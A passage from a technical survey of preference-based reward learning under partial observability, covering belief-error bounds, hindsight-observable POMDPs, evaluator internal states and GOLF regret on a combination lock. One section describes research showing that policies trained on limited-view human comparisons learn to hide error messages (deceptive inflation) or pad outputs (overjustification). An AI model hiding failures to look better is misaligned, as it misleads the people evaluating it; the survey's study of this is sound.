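The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a,s'))$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the vector $\theta$ is unknown. Emission probabilities have the same log-linear form. Every transition and observation therefore has positive probability, which excludes deterministic transitions, such as those of a robot whose commands always work.

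A stronger assumption ensures that the environment forgets its past. Let $\omega_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of two states under the same action, where the overlap of two distributions is one minus their total variation distance. Let $\omega_O$ be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of two states. Both minima also range over all candidate parameters. Zolnouri and Cayci require

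$$\lambda=(1-\omega_P)(4-3\omega_O)<1.$$

They extend a 2020 theorem by McDonald and Yüksel, which covers a filter that starts from a wrong belief but uses the right model. That theorem requires only $(1-\omega_P)(2-\omega_O)<1$. The stronger condition accounts for a wrong model, which adds a new error at every step.

The condition is harder to satisfy when the sensor is more informative. In the robot problem, $\omega_O=1-\alpha$, where $\alpha=2p-1$ is the revealing constant of a sensor with accuracy $p$. If each command leaves the robot in the wrong room with probability $q\le0.5$, then $\omega_P=2q$ and the condition becomes $(1-2q)(1+3\alpha)<1$.

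| Sensor accuracy $p$ | $\alpha$ | Probability $q$ of ending in the wrong room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | above 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | above 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | above 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | above 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | above 0.375 |

With the usual sensor, the robot's commands would have to fail about a third of the time. OMLE has no such requirement and needs fewer episodes when $\alpha$ is larger, so the two analyses suit almost opposite kinds of environment. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and that it can be conservative when dynamics are nearly deterministic.

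#### How belief errors accumulate

Let $b_t$ be the belief computed from the learned model and $b_t^\star$ the belief computed from the true one, both after the same observations and actions. If the learned transition and emission parameters are at distances $\delta_P$ and $\delta_O$ from the true ones, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{TV}(b_t,b_t^\star)\big]\le\frac{1-\lambda^t}{1-\lambda}\;B\Big(\delta_O+\frac{3-2\omega_O}{2}\,\delta_P\Big),$$

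where $B$ bounds the length of the feature vectors. The last factor is the error that the wrong model adds in one step. Older errors shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per step on average, so the total is a geometric sum and stays bounded however long the episode is. In a four-state example from the paper, $\lambda$ is 0.88, and the accumulated error is at most about eight times the error of one step.

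The learner needs this accuracy on every log in its dataset, so the paper also bounds the average belief error $\varepsilon_b$ along each log with high probability. That bound contains a term of at least

$$\frac{4\ln(2N/\delta)}{3H},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the allowed failure probability. The term remains even when the learned model is almost perfect.

To obtain the model, Zolnouri and Cayci analyse a version of expectation-maximization (EM), an iterative method that alternates between inferring the hidden states and improving the parameters. Each update rescales the gradient by an estimate of how strongly the features vary in each direction. If the initial estimate is close enough to the true parameters and the observations determine the parameters locally, the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration until it reaches a level set by the amount of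 data. The theorem takes the action sequence as given, so it does not cover how to explore.

#### The bound on the scores

Let $B_r$ bound the length of the state features and $r_\mu$ the length of the weight vector. Up to constants and logarithms, the estimated weights $\hat\mu$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}\;\lesssim\;\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac dN}+\frac{HB_r(1+HB_rr_\mu)}{\kappa\sqrt\zeta}\,\varepsilon_b+r_\mu\sqrt\zeta .$$

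The norm gives more weight to errors in directions where the compared logs differ. The number $\zeta$ keeps the norm well defined in directions that the comparisons don't cover, and the theorem sets $\zeta$ proportional to $H^2B_r^2\,\varepsilon_b(1+\varepsilon_b)$.

Only the first term shrinks as the evaluator answers more questions. With the prescribed $\zeta$, the other two are of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}$ for small belief errors, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. The P-OMLE bound similarly separates the two sources of error, but both vanish there because the learner keeps collecting data on the dynamics. Here the model is fixed, so its contribution to the bound remains.

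The constants make the floor high. In the paper's experiment on reward learning, $HB_r=1$ and $r_\mu=1$, which gives $\kappa\approx0.105$. At the smallest belief error tested, 0.05, the last two terms of the full bound add up to about 8, although the error being bounded can't exceed about 4.4 because both weight vectors have length at most 1. With these settings, the bound becomes informative only when $\varepsilon_b$ falls below about 0.013. For 1,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the term that remains for an almost perfect model keeps the certified $\varepsilon_b$ above this level unless episodes last more than a thousand steps. These figures are calculated from the theorem, and the estimator performs much better in simulation than the guarantee implies.

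#### What the experiments tested

The paper has three synthetic experiments, one for each stage. In the first, with 20 states and 25 steps, the belief error rises at the start of an episode and then levels off. It is roughly proportional to the parameter error and increases with $\lambda$, as the theorem predicts.

The second tests EM on five models with 25 states. With 80,000 trajectories, the median parameter error falls to 42% of its starting value after 20 iterations. Zolnouri and Cayci selected these models by checking conditions related to the theorem, so the result doesn't indicate how often EM succeeds in general.

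The third experiment adds errors of a chosen size to the beliefs and fits the scores to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduce the error in the weights, and larger belief errors generally increase it. It does not learn a POMDP or run a filter on one. None of the three experiments therefore tests the whole chain from trajectories to scores, and none trains a policy.

### The missing step to a good policy

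The main theorem bounds the error in the scores but not in the value of a policy. A corollary bounds the error in the estimated value of the policy that collected the data, with future rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The corollary multiplies the bound on the weights by $B_r/((1-\gamma)\sqrt\zeta)$. The bound on the weights always includes the term $2r_\mu\sqrt\zeta$, so the result is at least $2r_\mu B_r/(1-\gamma)$. Even without data, the values given by any two permitted weight vectors differ by at most this amount, so the corollary adds no information.

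None of the works discussed here proves a bound on the number of episodes and comparisons needed to find a near-optimal policy when the utility depends on states that the learner never sees.

The missing proof would have to address exploration. A good policy may reach beliefs that rarely occur in the dataset, where the scores can be very inaccurate without much effect on the bound. A policy that plans with wrong beliefs also takes different actions, which produce different histories. The filtering theorem only compares two beliefs along the same history. Zolnouri and Cayci name this feedback between beliefs and actions as future work.

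Reward-free OMLE could handle exploration, but it only guarantees accurate prediction of observations, which doesn't determine the posterior over hidden states. If the robot lands in a random room at every step, its readings are fair coin flips however accurate its sensor is. A model can then assign every log the correct probability and still be wrong about how likely each room is after a bright reading.

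### An evaluator who watches the states

If the evaluator sees which room the robot is in, the link applies to the actual utilities. The learner sees only the logs, for which the utility difference $D=u-u'$ is random. From the learner's point of view, the evaluator prefers the first trajectory with probability

$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(D)\mid\tau,\tau'\big],\qquad\text{which generally differs from}\qquad\sigma\big(\mathbb E[D\mid\tau,\tau']\big).$$

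Suppose that, given two logs, the difference is $+4$ with probability 0.3 and $-1$ with probability 0.7. Its mean is $+0.5$, so the first log is better on average. With the logistic link, however, the first trajectory wins with probability

$$0.3\times0.982+0.7\times0.269\approx0.483 .$$

A learner that applies the link to the mean predicts 62% but observes 48%, so it estimates the difference as about $-0.07$ and ranks the wrong log higher. The logistic function is nearly flat at 4, so a large gain raises the preference probability only slightly more than a moderate one.

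This breaks the algorithms in the previous two sections, because their confidence sets rely on a link applied to a function of the log. P2R would return the label $-0.07$ instead of $+0.5$, and repeating the comparison would reduce the label's noise but not this error. In P-OMLE, the true expected utility would lose about 0.04 in log-likelihood per comparison of such logs, relative to a utility that predicts 48%. With a margin of 10, the true utility would leave the confidence set after about 250 comparisons, and the optimism guarantee would no longer hold.

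The size of the problem depends on how much the utility varies given the logs. For the logistic link, the two win probabilities differ by at most 0.048 times the variance of $D$. The next table shows how the effect changes with the utility of finishing in the kitchen. It uses two robot logs, given which the probability of finishing there is 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

| Value of the kitchen | True mean difference | Win probability | Difference the learner infers |
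|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3 | 79.6% | 1.36 |
| 10 | 6 | 80.0% | 1.39 |

When the utilities are small, the bias is minor and a robust base algorithm could tolerate it. When they are large, the evaluator almost always picks the robot that is actually in the kitchen, so the win frequency reflects how reliable the logs are more than the utility of being in the kitchen. With a linear link the bias disappears, because the average of a linear function equals the function applied to the average.

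An evaluator's answers can look inconsistent even when their utility is consistent. Suppose each of three logs is compatible with three equally likely utilities: 20, 40 or 90 for the first, 10, 60 or 80 for the second, and 30, 50 or 70 for the third. Then the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in about 56% of comparisons. Assigning a single utility to each log cannot explain these frequencies.

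A learner could use the correct likelihood, which averages $\sigma(D)$ over the possible state sequences. This would require the joint posterior over whole sequences, since the distribution of a sum depends on how the states at different steps are jointly distributed. The likelihood would also no longer split into separate factors for the dynamics and the utility. The proofs of Wang and colleagues don't cover this model.

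This kind of evaluator is common in practice. Zolnouri and Cayci motivate their work with a dialogue system whose hidden state includes the user's goals and feelings. If that user is also the evaluator, they presumably know their own goals, so the link would apply to the true state, whereas the theorem applies it to the mean under the belief.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows that a robot can fail at its task when the reward model lacks information that determines the preferences. In a simulated task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. The trained robot succeeded in 97.3% of cases when the reward model saw all the relevant features, but in only 4.0% when some were missing, including the position of the food. In the second case, the robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had also put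 weight on a joint angle and on parts of the action that had nothing to do with the true reward. This failure comes mainly from missing inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over the link.

### States revealed after the episode

The learner can avoid the averaging problem if it also sees the states, even if only after each episode. During training, a ceiling camera might record which room the robot was in, although the finished robot will have only its light sensor. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting with ordinary, known rewards. Its other examples include robots trained in simulators and scheduling jobs in a data centre, where a job's length becomes known only once it finishes.

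Revealed states make the dynamics easy to estimate. The learner counts how often each state and action led to each next state, and how often each state produced each observation. The algorithm HOP-B then adds a bonus to the reward of rarely visited states and state-action pairs. Up to constants, logarithms and caps, the bonus is

$$H\sqrt{\frac{O}{n(s)}}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n$ counts visits. The first part reflects uncertainty about a state's observations, and the second reflects uncertainty about its transitions. HOP-B computes the best history-dependent policy for the estimated model with these bonuses, runs it, and updates the counts.

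Lee and colleagues prove that it finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SOH^5+SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, up to terms of lower order in $1/\varepsilon$. The revealing constant doesn't appear, so the result covers even the combination lock, where the states revealed after a failed attempt show which action was the mistake. For the two-room robot with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 512,000 episodes before constants, whatever the sensor's accuracy. The bound of Chen, Bai and Mei without revealed states rises from about 850,000 to about 765 million when the accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.51.

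Lee and colleagues show that the factor $SO$ is unavoidable by proving a lower bound of order $SO/\varepsilon^2$, which holds even if the learner sees each state immediately during training. The final policy must act on observations alone, so the learner has to learn which observations each state tends to produce. In their hard example, an episode ends in one of many small problems in which the right action depends on a hidden state. The observations are only slightly biased towards one half of the possible readings or the other, and the learner has to discover this bias separately for each problem.

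Comparisons fit this setting because, if both the evaluator and the learner know the states of the two episodes, the utility is a function of data the learner has, and the link function applies to a known difference. The features record which state-action pair occurred at each step, so the learner has no posterior to estimate.

For the dynamics, a suitable starting point is HOP-V, a second algorithm by Lee and colleagues. It works much like OMLE, but with separate likelihood tests for transitions and emissions. In each round it runs $H$ exploration policies, each of which takes one random action. Adding P-OMLE's test for the utility, one extra episode of the optimistic policy and one comparison per round should require

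$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4SA\,(SO+S^2A)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

rounds. The first term is the bound for HOP-V with finite tables, and the second is the utility term of P-OMLE with $HSA$ unknown scores. This is a substitution and not a theorem in either paper. It relies on HOP-V's error analysis holding for every candidate utility, which is plausible because that analysis measures errors in total variation. The bound would contain no revealing constant, and the number of observations would affect only the dynamics term.

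### An evaluator who sees less than the learner

An assistant that installs software may see every error message while its user sees only a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses preference comparisons made by evaluators with such limited information. In its model, the policy sees the full state, and the evaluator sees only observations $o$ of each trajectory. The evaluator has a belief about which state sequences could have produced $o$ and computes the expected utility $\bar u_B(o)$ under that belief. The link function maps the difference between two trajectories' expected utilities to the probability that the evaluator prefers the first.

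A learner that ignores the evaluator's limited view of the state treats the answers as judgements about the trajectories themselves. With deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, it learns $\bar u_B(o(\tau))$ up to a constant. Lang and colleagues show that a policy is then optimal under the learned utility if its trajectories look best to the evaluator on average.

The guarantees for P2R and P-OMLE don't prevent this. If the learner can compute the evaluator's view from its own log, then $\bar u_B(o(\tau))$ is a function of the log, and all the assumptions of Wang and colleagues can hold for it. The learner then finds a near-optimal policy for the wrong objective within the guaranteed number of episodes. This too is a deduction from the two papers combined.

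Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, with utility 1. If it fails, the assistant can show the error, which gives utility $-1$, or hide it, which gives utility $-1.1$ because the fault is then harder to repair. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns probability 0.8 to an untouched system, which has utility 0, and probability 0.2 to a hidden failure.

| Policy after a failure | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
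|---|---|---|
| Show the error | 0 | 0 |
| Hide the error | −0.05 | 0.39 |

The learner therefore chooses a policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy appears to perform better than it does. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy gives up utility to make good work visible, for instance by cluttering the output with overly detailed logs. Lang and colleagues prove that, with deterministic observations, a suboptimal policy learned this way shows at least one of the two failures.

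The evaluator's expectation had the right mean in the first case because the policy's action probabilities cancelled from the posterior. Here they don't cancel, because the policy reacts to information missing from the evaluator's log, so what an empty log means depends on the policy. If the evaluator knew that this assistant hides every failure, it would value an empty log at $-1.1$, and hiding failures would no longer benefit the assistant. Lang and colleagues confirm that the apparent value equals the true value for an ideal evaluator who knows the exact policy and the dynamics, but they call this case unrealistic.

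A learner that knows the evaluator's belief can only partly correct for it. In the example, the learner can infer from the comparisons that an empty log is worth $-0.22$ to the evaluator. Utilities of 0 for an untouched system and $-1.1$ for a hidden failure fit this number, but so do $-0.5$ and $+0.9$, under which the learner should hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the utility only up to a constant and a linear space of such alternatives, which they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless in some problems but allows an arbitrarily large loss in others. Their proof-of-concept experiments show that modelling the evaluator's limited view can improve the learned policy, though this requires a model of what the evaluator believes.

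## Hidden states in the evaluator

The evaluator can also have a state that the learner never sees. For example, a person reading a long text may grow bored or confused, which affects what they think of the next paragraph. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues analyse evaluators of this kind in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (2024; final version at ICLR 2025). In their model the environment's state is fully visible, so their results show how much harder a complicated utility makes learning when the dynamics are easy to learn.

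### Internal states and decoders

Kausik and colleagues call the model a PORMDP, a Markov decision process with partially observed reward states. At step $h$, the learner sees the state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$, and the next state depends only on these two. The evaluator has an internal state $u_h$ with distribution

$$u_h\sim w_h(s_1,u_1,a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},u_{h-1},a_{h-1},s_h,a_h).$$

The internal-state generator $w_h$ can depend on the episode's entire history so far. At $p$ chosen steps, the evaluator has a satisfaction $r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)$, and the learner receives feedback with mean $\sigma_h(r_h)$, such as a thumbs up or down. If the evaluator compares two trajectories, the feedback at each of these steps depends on the difference in satisfaction. A policy's value is the expected sum of the $p$ satisfactions. The number of visible states is $S$.

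Suppose the two-room robot has a camera that always shows which room it is in, and its owner dislikes movement. The owner starts each episode calm, becomes annoyed when the robot crosses between the rooms for the second time, and stays annoyed. Their satisfaction is 1 if they are calm and the robot is in the kitchen, and 0 otherwise. If they press a button at steps 2 and 4, then $p=2$. The robot can't see the owner's mood, but it can work it out by counting its crossings.

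The learner can't see the internal states, so it can't estimate $w_h$ directly. Kausik and colleagues show that it doesn't need to, because replacing $w_h$ with the distribution of $u_h$ given only the visible history doesn't change a policy's value. The same cancellation made it possible to replace a utility of the environment's hidden states with its expectation given the log.

If the evaluator's internal state is random given the visible history, averaging the feedback's logistic link over that state biases the learner's estimates, as also happens when the evaluator observes the environment's hidden state.

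The paper's guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the internal state is a deterministic, though unknown, function of the visible history. This function, the decoder $g_h$, belongs to a known class, and so does $r_h$. Combining the two gives

$$f_h(\tau_h)=r_h\big(s_h,\,g_h(\tau_{h-1}),\,a_h\big),$$

where $\tau_h$ is the visible history up to step $h$. The learner's task is then to learn $p$ unknown functions of the history, each from a known class $\mathcal F_h$. The assumption does not make these classes small, because a decoder could simply return the whole history, and then $f_h$ could be any function of it.

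The decoder uses only the current episode, so the model excludes an owner who is still annoyed about the previous one. The model also assumes a separate internal state for each trajectory in a comparison. A person who judges a trajectory more harshly after watching a frustrating one would violate this assumption.

Kausik and colleagues show how much a memoryless policy can lose even when the environment's state is visible. In their example, an episode starts in state $s_1$, and each later state is $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. The evaluator is satisfied only if the learner plays $a_2$ until $s_2$ first appears and $a_1$ from then on. A learner with memory can always do this. A memoryless policy in $s_1$ at step 3 chooses its action the same way whether or not $s_2$ appeared at step 2. The two cases are equally likely and need different actions, so the policy fails in at least a quarter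 of episodes, and its regret grows by at least 0.25 per episode.

### Do results for POMDPs apply?

PORMDPs are neither a special case nor a generalization of POMDPs. In a POMDP, the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the action, whereas the evaluator in a PORMDP may react to something that happened many steps ago. But the visible states in a PORMDP follow Markov dynamics, which the observations in a POMDP generally do not.

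PORMDPs and POMDPs differ mainly in size. A finite PORMDP can be rewritten as a POMDP whose hidden state records everything that has happened, including the evaluator's past internal states, but the number of hidden states then grows exponentially with $H$. Likewise, a POMDP can be rewritten as an environment with visible states by using the whole history as the state.

Kausik and colleagues argue that earlier results for POMDPs do not apply to their problem, even when the internal state follows Markov dynamics. In that case, the combined problem is a POMDP that can have more hidden states than observations. They write that the only guarantee they know of for such POMDPs, from *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, requires the reward to depend only on observations.

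The remark about the literature is too strong. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) also gives a bound for these POMDPs that is polynomial in $S$, $O$ and $H$ for policies with a short memory. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends OMLE to multiplayer games, where it needs a number of episodes polynomial in $S$, $A^m$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$ if the game is $m$-step weakly revealing. *Optimistic MLE*, which Kausik and colleagues cite, also covers multi-step observable POMDPs.

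The objection about rewards is sound in general, but it fails for the paper's own main example, a version of the combination lock. The lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options each. When the learner dials digit $h$, it hears a click with probability $q$ if all digits so far are correct, and silence otherwise. Each click is worth 1. Kausik and colleagues take the internal state to be the sequence dialled so far, which has 1,398,100 possible values for $A=4$ and $H=10$. However, the clicks depend only on whether that sequence is correct, so two hidden states are enough. If one treats each click as the next observation, after a dummy observation at the start, the emission matrix is

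$$\mathbb O=\begin{pmatrix}q&0\\1-q&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with clicks in the top row and the "correct so far" state in the left column. For $q=0.5$ its smaller singular value is about 0.44, so the lock is one-step weakly revealing. The reward is a known function of the observation, as Liu and colleagues require. Their theorem therefore bounds the regret by a polynomial in $A$, $H$ and $1/q$ times $\sqrt T$. This is a deduction from the two papers, not a theorem in either.

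The argument requires informative feedback at every digit. If the lock clicks only at the end, no earlier observation distinguishes the two states, and the multi-step theorem gives a bound exponential in $H$. The argument also requires the mean feedback to equal the reward. With a logistic link, a learner that counted each thumbs up as a reward of 1 would maximize the number of approvals, and the policy that does this may not have the highest utility.

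### POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI

POR-UCRL uses the visible dynamics directly and keeps the history only for the utility. Each episode has four steps.

1. For each feedback step $h$, the learner fits $f_h$ by least squares, minimizing the sum of $\big(\sigma_h(f_h(\tau_h))-o_h\big)^2$ over past episodes, where $o_h$ is the feedback. It keeps every function whose predictions are close to those of the best fit.
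2. It estimates the probability of each next state by counting how often each state-action pair led there, and keeps all transition tables near these frequencies.
3. It picks the policy, utility functions and transition table that together promise the highest value.
4. It runs the policy for one episode and records the trajectory and the feedback.

Let $d_{E,h}$ be the eluder dimension of $\mathcal F_h$, and $d_{C,h}$ the logarithm of the number of functions in $\mathcal F_h$, counted up to a small error. For satisfactions between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 of Kausik and colleagues bounds the regret by

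$$\tilde O\!\left(\Big(pS\sqrt{HA}+\frac1\kappa\sum_{h}\sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}}\Big)\sqrt T\right),$$

where the sum runs over the $p$ feedback steps. The printed theorem omits $1/\kappa$, but the factor appears in the proof. With feedback at every step, $\kappa$ depends only on the range of satisfaction at a single step. For a logistic link and a range of 1, $1/\kappa$ is about 5, compared with 22,000 for one judgement of a total that ranges up to 10.

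The first term is polynomial even though the utility depends on the whole history. To see why, let $\tilde P$ be a learned transition table, $P^\star$ the true one, and $\tilde V_{h+1}(\tau_h,s')$ the value still to come in the learned model after history $\tau_h$ and next state $s'$. The difference between a policy's values in the two models is the average, over real trajectories, of

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s'}\big[\tilde P(s'\mid s_h,a_h)-P^\star(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big]\,\tilde V_{h+1}(\tau_h,s').$$

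The history appears only in $\tilde V_{h+1}$, which is at most $p$. The bracket depends only on the current state and action, so data from all histories that lead to this pair reduce the same error. After $n$ visits to a pair, the error is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$. Over $T$ episodes, the learner makes $HT$ visits to $SA$ pairs, so the errors sum to at most order $S\sqrt{AHT}$.

A learner that treats each history as a separate state can't share data in this way. With ten visible states, ten actions and ten steps, POR-UCRL estimates 100 distributions over next states. The history-based learner has to estimate about $10^{17}$, most of them for histories it would never visit. Its dynamics term would be exponential in $H$.

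POR-UCBVI uses a single estimated model and adds an uncertainty bonus to each policy's value. The bonus includes the largest disagreement between plausible utilities on each trajectory, and an amount that shrinks as visits to a state-action pair accumulate. It must be large enough for all of the roughly $A^{(SA)^H}$ history-dependent policies at once. Kausik and colleagues instead require the utility estimates to be accurate on all $(SA)^H$ trajectories, which implies the same for the average under any policy. Only the logarithm of the number of trajectories, $H\ln(SA)$, enters the bound, and its factor of $H$ is the extra $H$ in POR-UCBVI's utility term. For two states, two actions and four steps, the logarithm is $\ln 256\approx5.5$, compared with about 177 if one counts policies.

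The table gives both sets of bounds, omitting logarithms and powers of $1/\kappa$. In the last row, $d_E$ and $d_C$ are the largest values over the feedback steps.

| | POR-UCRL | POR-UCBVI |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the dynamics | $pS\sqrt{HAT}$ | $p\,(H\sqrt{SA}+S\sqrt{HA})\sqrt T$ |
| Regret from the utility | $\sum_h\sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}\,T}$ | $\sum_h\sqrt{d_{E,h}(d_{C,h}+H)\,T}$ |
| Sample complexity | $p^2(HS^2A+d_Ed_C)/\varepsilon^2$ | $p^2\big(HSA\max(H,S)+d_E\max(d_C,H)\big)/\varepsilon^2$ |

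Kausik and colleagues compare the last row with P-OMLE and conclude that their methods need less feedback. For P-OMLE, they give a bound of $H^2(S^2A+d_Ed_C)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in finite environments with visible states. However, the two bounds use different scales. P-OMLE allows utilities up to $H$, while the POR-UCRL bound treats the range $B$ of each satisfaction as a constant. The POR-UCRL proof has a factor of $B$ in the dynamics term, so setting $p=1$ and $B=H$ gives $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which is larger than the corresponding term for P-OMLE.

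POR-UCRL learns from ratings of single trajectories, but it can also learn from comparisons against a fixed policy, because each comparison also gives one noisy answer about a new trajectory. The paper gives a separate method for learners that must choose both trajectories well.

### The lock with one click or ten

With $A=4$ and $H=10$, the lock has $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ codes. If the lock can click only at the last digit, the learner must search through whole codes, as with the earlier lock. Kausik and colleagues treat each code as a separate option in a bandit problem and conclude that any algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{A^HT}$, or $1{,}024\sqrt T$ here.

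The $\sqrt{A^HT}$ lower bound on regret can't hold for large $T$ in the lock as defined, because wrong codes never click. A learner can try the codes in turn, repeating the list until one clicks, and then keep using that code. For $q=0.5$, it takes on average about 1.57 million episodes to find the code and loses about 790,000 in total, however long it continues. Over 100 million episodes, a loss of $1{,}024\sqrt T$ would exceed 10 million. The standard bandit bound assumes that wrong options also give noisy feedback. Comparisons have this noise, because two wrong codes are equally good and each wins half the time. With such noise, the order $\sqrt{A^HT}$ is correct once $T$ exceeds $A^H$, if the right code's advantage is small enough for the given $T$. In both versions, the time needed to find the code is exponential in $H$.

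If the lock can click at every digit, the learner can find one digit at a time. It tries the four options for the first digit until one clicks, then keeps that digit and moves on to the next. For $q=0.5$, each digit takes 6.5 tries on average, so the whole code takes about 65 episodes.

Comparisons at every digit work almost as well. Suppose satisfaction at each digit is 1 for a correct sequence and 0 for an incorrect one. The evaluator compares each attempt with a stored code, digit by digit, using a logistic link. For each new digit, the right option wins about 23 percentage points more often than the others. Comparing each option 100 times and keeping the one that wins most often takes 4,000 episodes and finds the whole code with probability above 99%.

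The regret bound for POR-UCRL is too large for a problem this easy. The class $\mathcal F_h$ contains one function for each sequence of $h$ digits, so its eluder dimension is about $4^h$, even though $d_{C,h}$ is only $h\ln4$. Summing over the ten steps gives about $7{,}200\sqrt T$, before constants. The dynamics term adds only $63\sqrt T$, and even that is unnecessary because the lock has a single visible state.

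Kausik and colleagues conclude that POR-UCRL is exponentially worse than the ideal solution because it fits the function for each digit separately. But their result concerns only the bound, and a direct count, which is not in the paper, shows that the algorithm does much better. POR-UCRL always picks a code that could still click at every digit, because the true code could, and no code can do better than that. If its choice first goes wrong at digit $h$, the episode adds evidence against one specific sequence, which consists of the correct first $h-1$ digits and the wrong one. If $\beta$ is the width of the confidence set, this sequence is no longer plausible after about $4\beta/q^2$ such episodes. There are only $H(A-1)=30$ such sequences, so for $q=0.5$ POR-UCRL tries wrong codes at most about $480\beta$ times, and $\beta$ grows only logarithmically with the numbers of codes and episodes.

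### GOLF on histories

Kausik and colleagues do give an analysis of GOLF that exploits the order of the digits. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) introduced GOLF for environments with visible states. Rather than a transition model, the algorithm learns functions $Q_h$ that give the highest expected total reward from step $h$ on, for each state and action. The correct functions satisfy the Bellman equation $Q_h=\mathcal T_hQ_{h+1}$, where $\mathcal T_hQ_{h+1}$ is the expected reward at step $h$ plus the expected maximum of $Q_{h+1}$ over actions in the next state. GOLF keeps all candidates $(Q_1,\dots,Q_H)$ that nearly satisfy this equation on the data, and acts on the one with the highest predicted total reward.

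To use GOLF in a PORMDP, one treats the whole history as the state. The class of candidates matters, not the huge number of histories, because GOLF never estimates how one history leads to another. In the lock with ten clicks, there is one candidate for each code $c$, which predicts a reward of $q$ for every remaining digit as long as the learner has followed $c$. The class should contain only candidates that use the same code at every step. If the learner could combine a $Q_1$ from one code with a $Q_2$ from another, it would have $4^{55}$ candidates instead of $4^{10}$. Kausik and colleagues therefore recommend training one shared network for all steps instead of a separate one for each.

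The usual bound for GOLF depends on the Bellman-eluder dimension. This counts how many policies in a row can reveal an error in the Bellman equation that the data from earlier policies did not show. For the candidate of code $c$, the error at step $h$ is

$$q\,\mathbf 1[\text{the first }h\text{ digits follow }c]-q\,\mathbf 1[\text{the first }h\text{ digits are correct}].$$

At the last digit, each wrong code produces an error that appears only when the learner dials that code, so the dimension is at least $A^H-2$, or 1,048,574, even with ten clicks.

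However, a sensible learner never has to correct most of these errors. By the time it works on the last digit, it has already ruled out all candidates that are wrong about any of the first nine. The history-aware Bellman-eluder dimension, $d_{\text{HABE}}$, therefore includes at step $h$ only candidates whose average Bellman errors at all earlier steps are at most some threshold $\eta$. In the lock, these errors must be zero if $\eta<q$, so the first $h-1$ digits are correct and only $A$ choices remain for digit $h$. The dimension is therefore at most $A=4$.

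Theorem 2 of Kausik and colleagues bounds the regret of GOLF by order

$$pH\sqrt{d_{\text{HABE}}\,d_{C,\mathcal Q}\,T},$$

up to logarithms, where $d_{C,\mathcal Q}$ is the log-size of the class of candidates together with an auxiliary class that GOLF uses. The proof divides the episodes into two groups for each step $h$. In some episodes, the chosen candidate has an error above $\eta$ at an earlier step. The number of these is limited, at most of order $p^2\beta/\eta^2$ times the dimension for each earlier step, so they add a cost that grows at most logarithmically with $T$. In all other episodes, the errors before step $h$ are small and the smaller dimension applies.

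The table shows the results for the lock with $A=4$ and $H=10$, before constants and taking $d_{C,\mathcal Q}=\ln4^{10}\approx13.9$. The first row assumes $q=0.5$.

| | One possible click, at the end | A possible click at each digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of episodes for the simple search | 1.57 million | 65 |
| Bellman-eluder dimension | at least 1,048,574 | at least 1,048,574 |
| History-aware dimension | at least 1,048,574 | 4 |
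| Regret bound for POR-UCRL | $3{,}800\sqrt T$ | $7{,}200\sqrt T$ |
| Regret bound for GOLF | $38{,}000\sqrt T$ | $745\sqrt T$ |

The dimension falls by a factor of more than 260,000, but the regret bound of $745\sqrt T$ for ten clicks is only about 27% below the lower bound of $1{,}024\sqrt T$ for one click, partly because it contains the factor $pH=100$. The best value is also ten times higher with ten clicks, so the regret bound relative to this value is only about $75\sqrt T$. For 20 digits, the bound for GOLF rises to about $4{,}200\sqrt T$, while the lower bound for one click rises to more than $1{,}000{,}000\sqrt T$.

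With only one possible click, the history-aware dimension is no smaller than the usual one. All rewards before the last digit are zero, so every candidate satisfies the Bellman equation at the earlier steps and the restriction excludes none of them. Neither dimension is always smaller.

GOLF as printed does not include the link function, and its bound has no slope constant. It therefore suits feedback whose mean equals the reward, as in the lock. *Eluder dimension* (2026) extends GOLF from squared loss to other loss functions in environments with visible states. For logistic linear models, earlier bounds of this kind have a slope factor in their leading term. The paper aims to remove this factor with a localised version of the eluder dimension.

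### Easy dynamics and hard utilities

When Kausik and colleagues assume known dynamics, the regret bound for POR-UCRL no longer depends on $S$, but its utility term stays the same. With a visible state, the learner therefore needs no samples to learn hidden dynamics, but an unstructured utility is no easier to learn.

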